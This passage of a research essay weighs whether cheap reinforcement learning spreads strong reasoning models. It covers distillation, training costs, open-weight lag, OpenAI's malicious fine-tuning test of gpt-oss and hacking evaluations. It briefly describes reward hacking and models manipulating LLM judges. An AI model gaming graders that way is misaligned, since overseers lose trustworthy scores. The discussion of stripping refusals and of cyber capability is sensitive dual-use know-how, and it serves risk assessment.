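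On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42% when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen. Training on much harder problems worked less well. Reinforcement learning could also carry the model's skills over to a new kind of story, even for problems of 20 operations, when simple examples of that kind made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

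On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new ability because they tested models on mathematics and code, which their pretraining had covered heavily. But reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model tasks just beyond its reach. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model 119 basic operations on grids of coloured cells, then tried to train it with GRPO to combine two of them in one program. All four versions of the training failed, with pass@64 at 1% or less. A hundred worked examples that required two operations raised pass@64 to about 18%, and 250 raised it to 34%.

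GRPO added two points at 64 attempts when it started from the model given a hundred examples, but produced no detectable gain at 512. Partial credit had made training work on the robot puzzles, but it made no detectable difference here.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found the same dependence on examples. They taught copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, none of the models had developed a new method. Those taught one method levelled off at 50 to 60% accuracy, while the one taught both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited each puzzle.

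There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give models new abilities, but it comes from long or carefully staged training on narrow families of puzzles. The runs that cost a few dollars are short and use familiar mathematics, where reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable.

### What more reinforcement learning would buy

A developer could also train for longer. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the returns from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, accuracy on AIME rises from about 20% to 80% as inference compute, the computing used to answer each question, grows a hundredfold. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so the same 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases in training compute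 instead of two, or 10,000 times as much compute.

The number is approximate, since Ord's own readings give about 4,300 when the slope isn't rounded to a half. A later chart for o3 supports the larger figure, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is thin evidence, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axes. Reinforcement learning has probably also become more efficient since o1 and o3. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If a doubled slope held at OpenAI's scale, Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI agrees that inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but adds that reinforcement learning lets models solve some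 tasks that no amount of inference compute could solve before.

Returns diminish quickly under either estimate. On Ord's slope, each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last, and on a slope twice as steep it costs about three times as much. OpenAI's first gains were cheap because it started with so little reinforcement learning, which Ord thinks added only about 1% to the cost of training the base model. People with small budgets can get similar early gains, but they can't afford many more after that.

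### Starting models and teachers

A strong starting model is the easiest input to get because anyone can download one, but the starting model's quality limits what training can achieve. With the method of Akgül and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the six mathematics tests rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Mistral-7B, an older model of the same size, rose from 5.6% to 8.9%, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve it at all. Spending $8 on training can't make up for a weak starting model, though a buyer can download a better one. Access to strong models also depends on companies continuing to release their weights.

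Distillation can add what the starting model lacks. A stronger model, called the teacher, writes out full solutions to many problems. The developer discards solutions with wrong answers and trains the smaller model, the student, to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pretraining. The student learns from every token of a solution, whereas in simple reinforcement learning a model gets a single right or wrong for the whole attempt. The student can also learn steps it would never have produced on its own.

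DeepSeek did this on a large scale. Guo and colleagues report that it used a partly trained version of R1 to write several answers to each problem and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek trained its own base model on these 800,000 samples before R1's last round of reinforcement learning. It also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. One of these, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was the starting point for the $42 Open-RS3 run. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 GPU-hours to create the examples, which comes to about one cent per sample.

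Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts $k$, which models trained with reinforcement learning did not. Much of the ability in the cheapest reasoning models therefore probably came from a teacher model. R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough processors can use it as a teacher, while the companies behind closed models try to restrict distillation. Epoch AI considers heavily distilled models more brittle and suspects that benchmarks overstate their ability.

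### Tasks with automatic checks

In mathematics, a training task is just a problem and its answer, and developers can download tens of thousands of them. Training for most other work requires an environment, which is software for the model to act in, such as an imitation spreadsheet program. Each task also needs instructions and a grader that scores the result.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use environments. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good imitation of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 50 problems that Akgül and colleagues used would cost $10,000 to $100,000, compared with $4 to $25 for the training.

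Large companies can afford reinforcement learning environments. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

Spending more doesn't guarantee good tasks. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the code it is supposed to repair. Builders need many rounds of testing to prevent this. Even expensive tasks are also useless if the starting model is too weak for them. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

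Small teams have some cheap options. Public code repositories often come with tests that can serve as graders, and Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments. Sellers charge a fifth to a quarter as much for tasks they can also sell to other customers. But if no environment exists for a specialized task, someone has to build one.

### Skilled people

Copying a published recipe takes ordinary engineering skill because the code is available, but writing new tasks is harder. According to Barber and Denain, task writers need knowledge of the subject and a good feel for what models can do more than they need expertise in machine learning. Their interviewees had more trouble managing these experts and checking their work than finding them.

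Judgement about training is also scarce. In the robot puzzle experiment, the success rate stayed below 1% for 450 steps before the breakthrough. Someone paying by the hour with no reason to expect one would probably have stopped.

### What carries over from mathematics

The second premise holds for mathematics and for programming exercises with tests. Good starting models, problems and code are free, and the pass@k results look much the same in both fields. Training should also be cheap for other short tasks that a program can check and a downloaded model sometimes gets right.

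The gains from reasoning training carry over poorly to tasks that depend on knowledge. Tu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason. On a test of factual questions, the original left 1,136 unanswered and the reasoning version only 103. But on the questions both answered, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. The reasoning version guessed more often without showing any gain in knowledge. R1 scored 34.6%, up from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3, so this may not hold for very large models.

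Tasks that combine several skills are another weak point. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that needed both, and they stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Its example is an assistant that has to search a database and then use the result in its next step. Training for such work needs multi-step environments, which are the expensive ones.

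Long tasks also make each attempt more expensive. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. He estimates that pretraining provides about three bits per token, while a software task at the limit of a model's ability may take a million tokens to yield that one bit. PocketRL's price of $24 for 100 updates of a 27-billion-parameter model assumed attempts of at most 3,000 tokens. With a million tokens per attempt and the same price per token, those updates would cost about $8,000. The actual cost would be higher, because later tokens in a long text take more computing. Ord therefore suspects that reinforcement learning will deepen the skills developers train without producing the broad improvements that came from pretraining.

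The cheap recipes need a program that can check the result, so they don't work when success depends on a laboratory experiment or on how another person reacts. Developers can use a language model as the judge instead, but Tu and colleagues warn that small changes in a judge's setup can move scores by as much as the gains that researchers report. They also warn that models can manipulate judges. When that happens, reinforcement learning rewards answers that fool the judge.

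## Who gains when training gets cheaper

According to Premise 3, cheap training lets more people have strong reasoning models. Whether this follows depends on what the largest developers do with the same savings and on what everyone else can already download.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of what falling costs do. A developer invests $i$ dollars. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, $f_h(i)$, and algorithms determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

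$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve over time. It cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy.

When training gets cheaper, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). Actors can also get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect), whether that budget is large or small.

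Suppose that a large developer spends $100 million on each training run, a small team spends $100,000, and some capability X would cost $400 million today. Suppose also that the cost of any fixed capability falls fourfold each year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes a similar rate: hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, or 3.9 together.

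| Year | Cost of capability X | Value of a $100 million run at year-0 prices | Value of a $100,000 run at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | $100 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $100 million | $400 million | $400,000 |
| 3 | $6.3 million | $6.4 billion | $6.4 million |
| 6 | $98,000 | $410 billion | $410 million |

The large developer reaches X in year 1 and the small team in year 6. The delay depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the yearly improvement:

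$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(1000)}{\ln(4)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

A faster fall in cost shortens the delay before other actors reach a capability, but it does not change who reaches it first. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time a second actor reaches a dangerous capability, the largest developer has a more advanced model, which defenders may be able to use. They add that this may not help in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

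The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues state these assumptions and later relax them. The first is clearly false. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate that the leaders' spending has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, each year adds about 11 months to the small team's delay in matching the large developer's latest results.

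The record so far fits the prediction that big spenders come first. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. But nationality is only a rough proxy for spending.

### Whether small developers catch up

A thousandfold difference in spending might make little difference to what the models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that low-budget models, which they call "meek", will eventually draw level with the best. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Loss falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

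$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest.

They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more each year. With their numbers, the difference in loss after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L = 0.85\,\big(3.9^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\big)$$

The 0.85 is the removable part of the loss at the start, 3.9 is the yearly improvement shared by both developers, and 14 is that improvement multiplied by the leader's growth in spending. The gap is 0.12 after one year, peaks at 0.20 after just over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

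The twenty-year figure is unrealistic, because by then the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on a single training run. After ten years, the leader would be spending a believable amount, about $340 million, and the gap would already be less than half its peak. If the leader then stopped raising its spending, the gap would close slightly faster.

But models with a small gap in loss can differ greatly in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that models always converge on measures with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but that the gap usually persists on measures without one. For example, if one model gets 99% of steps right and another 99.5%, they are hard to tell apart on single steps. But if one wrong step makes the whole task fail, the first model completes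 half of all 69-step tasks, while the second completes half of all 138-step tasks.

Who gains from cheaper training depends on what a would-be misuser needs. Fogelson and colleagues think that some dangers have a fixed capability threshold, such as the ability to reliably automate a phishing campaign. Once a cheap model crosses that threshold, better models elsewhere change little, just as any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion even though stronger chess engines exist. For other purposes, having a better model still matters, for instance when an attacker has to adapt to active defenders.

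All of this concerns pretraining, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it extends to reinforcement learning. They expect models to converge because all of them approach the same limit, a perfect prediction of human text, but reinforcement learning can teach skills that go beyond imitating people.

The best evidence on this comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning responds to compute. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that the success rate $R$ follows an S-shaped curve:

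$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model's performance starts at $R_0$, climbs fastest when training compute is around $C_{\text{mid}}$, and levels off at a ceiling $A$. A small developer with the same model could therefore approach the leader's result in time. But developers can raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and using a larger model also raised it. Small developers can copy the precision change for almost nothing, but they have to pay for a larger model.

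Developers with less compute may also have to wait a long time to catch up. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance usually levels off only at amounts of compute far beyond what they can reach. Until then, it rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a developer with a thousand times as much compute keeps the same lead from year to year. The gap starts to close only when the leader's performance is close to levelling off.

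### Efficiency gains that need scale

Small developers will also fall behind if new algorithms help them less than they help the leaders. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it brings large benefits only in large training runs. Their main compute-dependent example is the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, but in small models it can do worse than the architectures it replaced.

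In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, reports that three compute-independent innovations together saved a factor of about 3.5 in their tests on a small model. He thinks compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of all gains to date.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments with even smaller models. Algorithms had been estimated to have become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but their small-scale experiments could account for a factor of less than 100. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and they extrapolated that it was in the hundreds at the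 scale of 2023.

In the example above, if the small team's costs only halved each year, it would reach capability X in year 12 instead of year 6.

However, the "small" runs for which algorithms improved only about 20-fold used 10¹⁶ FLOP, which costs a few cents today at $2 per A100-hour. At that price, $100,000 buys about 2 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 1.3 × 10²² that the study uses as its scale for 2023, so a team with that budget gets nearly all the gains the study measured. Someone with $50 gets much smaller gains, and even the $100,000 team might miss newer innovations that work only at the scale of today's largest runs.

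Neither group studied reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues did, and found that methods which look better at small budgets can do worse at large ones, so small teams may well choose methods that don't scale. But they also found that the early part of a run predicts the rest quite well, and published the recipe that worked best. Small developers may have more trouble copying what closed laboratories learn from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these laboratories could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback.

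Downloading a model avoids most of these difficulties. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, a design that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent. Anyone who downloads V3 benefits from that design without running a large training job.

### How far open-weight models trail

For people who download models, the capability lag matters more than their own training budget. One estimate of the lag from May 2026 was four months, and another from December was three.

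The May figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as matching the best model if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher on the original estimates, the average rose to six months.

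In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

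These figures do not show that the lag shrank from four months to three. Raschka's test is closer to Epoch AI's strict version, which gave six months. His figure is also for a single day, and the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier models show no clear trend either. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

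The true lag is probably longer than these figures. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

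Even ten months is much shorter than the five years in the example. Budgets explain part of the difference, since companies such as Moonshot have far more than $100,000 to spend. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its much less certain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. By the formula above, an elevenfold difference should mean a delay of 21 months, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Distillation and published research may have helped it catch up faster, or it may look better on benchmarks than it is.

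### Downloading instead of training

Someone who can download a strong reasoning model doesn't need to train one, so the cost of training may not matter to them. This is a serious problem for the whole argument, because premise 3 could be true for reasons that have little to do with premise 1.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model's weights lets other people use it without the compute needed to train it. Suppose we add a company with $10 million to the example. It can afford to train a model with capability X by year 3, and if it then releases the model, the small team gets X three years before it could have trained such a model itself. Cheaper training still helped, because it let the company afford X. But when the small team gets X now depends much more on the company's willingness to publish than on the team's own budget, and one such company is enough. How much cheaper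 training helps the people who use a released model varies from case to case.

A student with $50 could pay for about ten PocketRL runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. But Qwen3.8-27B is free to download and does slightly better on MATH-500 without that training. The student could also pay for a hosted copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Ignoring the small charge for input, $50 buys about 500 answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model far stronger than anything the student could train. The student therefore benefits from the open release of models, and training helps only if they have an unusual task that released models do badly.

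A criminal group that uses a downloaded model unchanged gains only from open release. It would be no worse off if reinforcement learning cost a thousand times more, provided that some company still paid for it and published the resulting model. The group does give up some capability by avoiding closed models. In hacking, open models lagged closed ones by six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by four to seven months according to a British government institute cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

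Cheap training starts to matter if the same group wants a model specialized for a narrow task. Nobody is likely to release a model trained for one gang's particular fraud, so the group would have to train its own. Akgül and colleagues spent $25 on training that would have cost an estimated $103,000 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a difference of that size could decide whether a small group tries at all. The group would still need a good open-weight model to start from. It would also need tasks with automatic checks, which can cost far more than the training. If specialist training adds little, the group might do just as well by waiting a few months for the next general release.

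Access to some specialist models doesn't depend on open release. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, which took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or around $440 of computing at $2 per A100-hour. A small group with the data and expertise can afford to train a model like this itself. But AlphaFold is not a language model, and its low cost is unrelated to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

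A small state with 512 GPUs has the most to gain from combining open weights with cheaper reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the same number of GPUs for R1, and the reinforcement learning took less than 12 days in total. The state could do something similar with a downloaded model, for purposes that no company would train for. Without open weights, it would have to start with pretraining. Sanderson and colleagues report that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, which comes to seven and a half months on 512 GPUs if nothing goes wrong. The state would then have a base model more than two years out of date. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about twelve years at the same efficiency.

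Open release therefore saves the state years, and cheap reinforcement learning lets it adapt the model without outside help. If companies stopped releasing their models, the state, unlike the student or the criminals, could keep building its own, though slowly.

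## What further training adds for a malicious user

According to premise 4, some people who obtain strong reasoning models can do serious harm with them. These people can already download strong models, so cheap training matters here only for what it adds to those models.

Further training could help a malicious user in four ways. It could stop the model from refusing harmful requests, make it better at one narrow task, or produce a smaller model that is cheap enough to use on a large scale. It could also free the user from depending on a company that might notice what they are doing. Reinforcement learning matters mainly for improving performance on narrow tasks and, to a lesser extent, for producing smaller models.

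### Where reinforcement learning helps

Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply train this behaviour away, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). This doesn't require reinforcement learning, and most people don't have to do the training themselves, because one person can publish a modified copy for everyone else to download. The price of reinforcement learning therefore has almost no effect on how many people can get a model that doesn't refuse these requests.

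Reinforcement learning is more useful to someone who wants a model to improve at a particular task, if a program can check the results. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a security model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's scores rose by about 6 to 10 points on tasks that require analysis, such as classifying software flaws by type of weakness, but changed by less than 3 points on tests of security knowledge.

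A small specialised model can also beat larger general ones. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to choose defences in a simulated attack on a network. By their measure, its choices were less than half as exploitable as those of the best commercial model they tested. The comparison was weak, though, because the commercial models were cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, had no training for this task, and all did worse than a baseline that involved no reasoning.

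A model's size matters to anyone who wants to run it many times or on their own machines. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just loading them takes 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost about $40 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. A model with 4 billion parameters fits on one consumer graphics card.

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model of that size for security teams that can't send sensitive data to an outside company. Its task was to gain administrator rights on test computers where it already had an ordinary account. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%, only about a quarter of the total gain. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time but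 cost about 83 times as much per success.

The small model's skill was narrow. It made ten attempts at each of 12 scenarios and failed eight times. All eight failures were in the one family of weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training, where it succeeded in only two of ten attempts.

A user with enough hardware can be independent of a model's developer without any training, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw a privately run copy, as Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). But the models that run on ordinary machines may be too weak. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a search for software bugs in which a small distilled Qwen model couldn't follow the procedure, so the tester used the much larger GLM-5.1, hosted by its developer, Z.ai. A criminal who did the same would depend on a hosted service again. Training a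 small model well enough to do the job would avoid this, so independence can indirectly require training.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the first two gains before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025. Developers usually estimated the risk of an open release by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will use a modified one. They therefore tried malicious fine-tuning, training the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks to find out how dangerous it could become.

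They imagined a skilled attacker who had good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek used for R1. If expert training on that scale adds little, a $50 run by an amateur should add even less.

Wallace and colleagues first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, without damaging its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and the biology version also with the open-weight models Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and an updated R1.

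OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for instance by helping novices create a known biological threat. It rated o3 below that level.

The biology training raised many scores substantially. The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the updated R1. Overall, it matched or slightly beat the other open-weight models. But Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, so an attacker could probably get more out of them than the comparison shows.

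The cybersecurity training barely improved performance. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several connected steps, every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it use a browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. It mostly failed there for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks. The attacker's main gain was therefore a model that didn't refuse requests and could search the web, and producing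 one doesn't take millions of dollars.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High, and the results contributed to the decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues warned against comparing each release only with existing models, because small steps can add up to a dangerous level.

OpenAI was testing a model it was about to release, so outside review was important. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, made 17 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met. The exception was its request for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't reveal them, so outsiders can see the scores but can't check whether they support the rating.

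The study is now mainly of historical interest. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger than o3. We can't infer from gpt-oss staying below High whether these newer models would. The finding that expensive cybersecurity training added little may apply better to them, at least to those that their developers have already trained heavily.

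Not every later release had a test like this. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta released after comparing it with gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it planned to include such tests in future. But a malicious user without that expertise could use a retrained copy published by an expert. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release.

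### Two models with the same base

A 2026 comparison suggests that post-training can matter much more than it did for gpt-oss. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared five open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.7. Each had to find crackaddr, a well-known software bug, in four forms: the original source code, a rewritten version, a compiled program and a deliberately obscured compiled program.

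When the models worked through Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, four of the five open-weight models did much worse than Opus, while GLM-5.1 matched it on all four forms. GLM-5 has the same base model as GLM-5.1 but fell behind, so the difference must come from post-training. Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than a model's architecture. A better harness (the software that organizes the model's work) also closed most of the gap for the other models without any training.

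The evidence is narrow, since all four tests used versions of one bug and Iozzo made only ten runs per model and version with the better harness. It also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or some other kind of post-training made the difference. Z.ai did the post-training with a large company's resources, so a small group might not be able to repeat it, but the group wouldn't need to because it could download GLM-5.1.

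Iozzo regards a released model's abilities as a minimum that sophisticated attackers could raise with fine-tuning. GLM-5 clearly had room for improvement, but in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, further training added little. How much an attacker can gain depends on how much the developer has left to improve.

### What automation does to the cost

A model that rarely succeeds can still be worth using if attempts are cheap and the user can make a great many of them. Suppose that training costs $F$, each attempt costs $c$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Then $N$ attempts cost $F + Nc$ and produce $Np$ successes on average, so the cost per success is

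$$\frac{F}{Np}+\frac{c}{p}$$

The table's success rate of 1% and cost of $0.30 per attempt are invented. The assumed training cost is $8,000 in the middle column and a hundredth of that in the last.

| Attempts | Cost per success, $8,000 training | Cost per success, $80 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $830 | $38 |
| 10,000 | $110 | $31 |
| 100,000 | $38 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | $31 | $30 |

Cheaper training makes a large difference to someone who makes a thousand attempts but almost none to someone who makes a million. At a million attempts, nearly all the cost per success is $c/p$, the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. A smaller model reduces $c$, and specialist training raises $p$.

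Training also has to save money compared with using the original model. If the original succeeded half as often at the same price per attempt, each success would cost $60. Training would then save $30 per success and pay for itself after about 267 successes, or 27,000 attempts. Normann and colleagues did a similar calculation with estimated real costs and found that their training would pay for itself after roughly 700 successes, compared with using Claude Opus 4.7.

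Thirty cents per attempt is a plausible price for simple work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic tasks in tests by the security company Forescout, and that all the test tasks cost less than $0.70. Harder tasks need longer attempts or more expensive models.

The formula leaves out skilled labour. *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a 2025 demonstration in which a security specialist spent three months and about $1,500 training an open-weight model that beat leading general models at one narrow task.

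It also treats failed attempts as harmless to the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code on a private machine. On a live system, where failures can expose the attacker, needing that many would probably deter them.

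Later attempts are also less likely to succeed, because defenders repair weaknesses and block methods that have worked before. If defenders cut the success rate in the example from 1% to 0.1%, each success would cost at least $300, even if the training were free.

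## Evidence of misuse in hacking, biology, fraud and persuasion

The evidence for premise 4 is strongest in hacking. Open-weight models can now break into some simulated company networks on their own, and British and American agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. In biology, open models answer questions that closed models tend to refuse, but there is little evidence that the answers let a novice do dangerous work. Models from 2024 already wrote well enough for fraud and propaganda. Almost all of this evidence comes from models that people used without modification, so it is much more relevant to open release than to cheap training.

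### Hacking in simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the eight hardest normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro.

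AISI also tested the models on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the best models at hacking. It isn't clear whether models stall because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they can't follow a long plan through.

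AISI estimated from these results that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. The two organisations used different methods, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer. AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, because it made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance.

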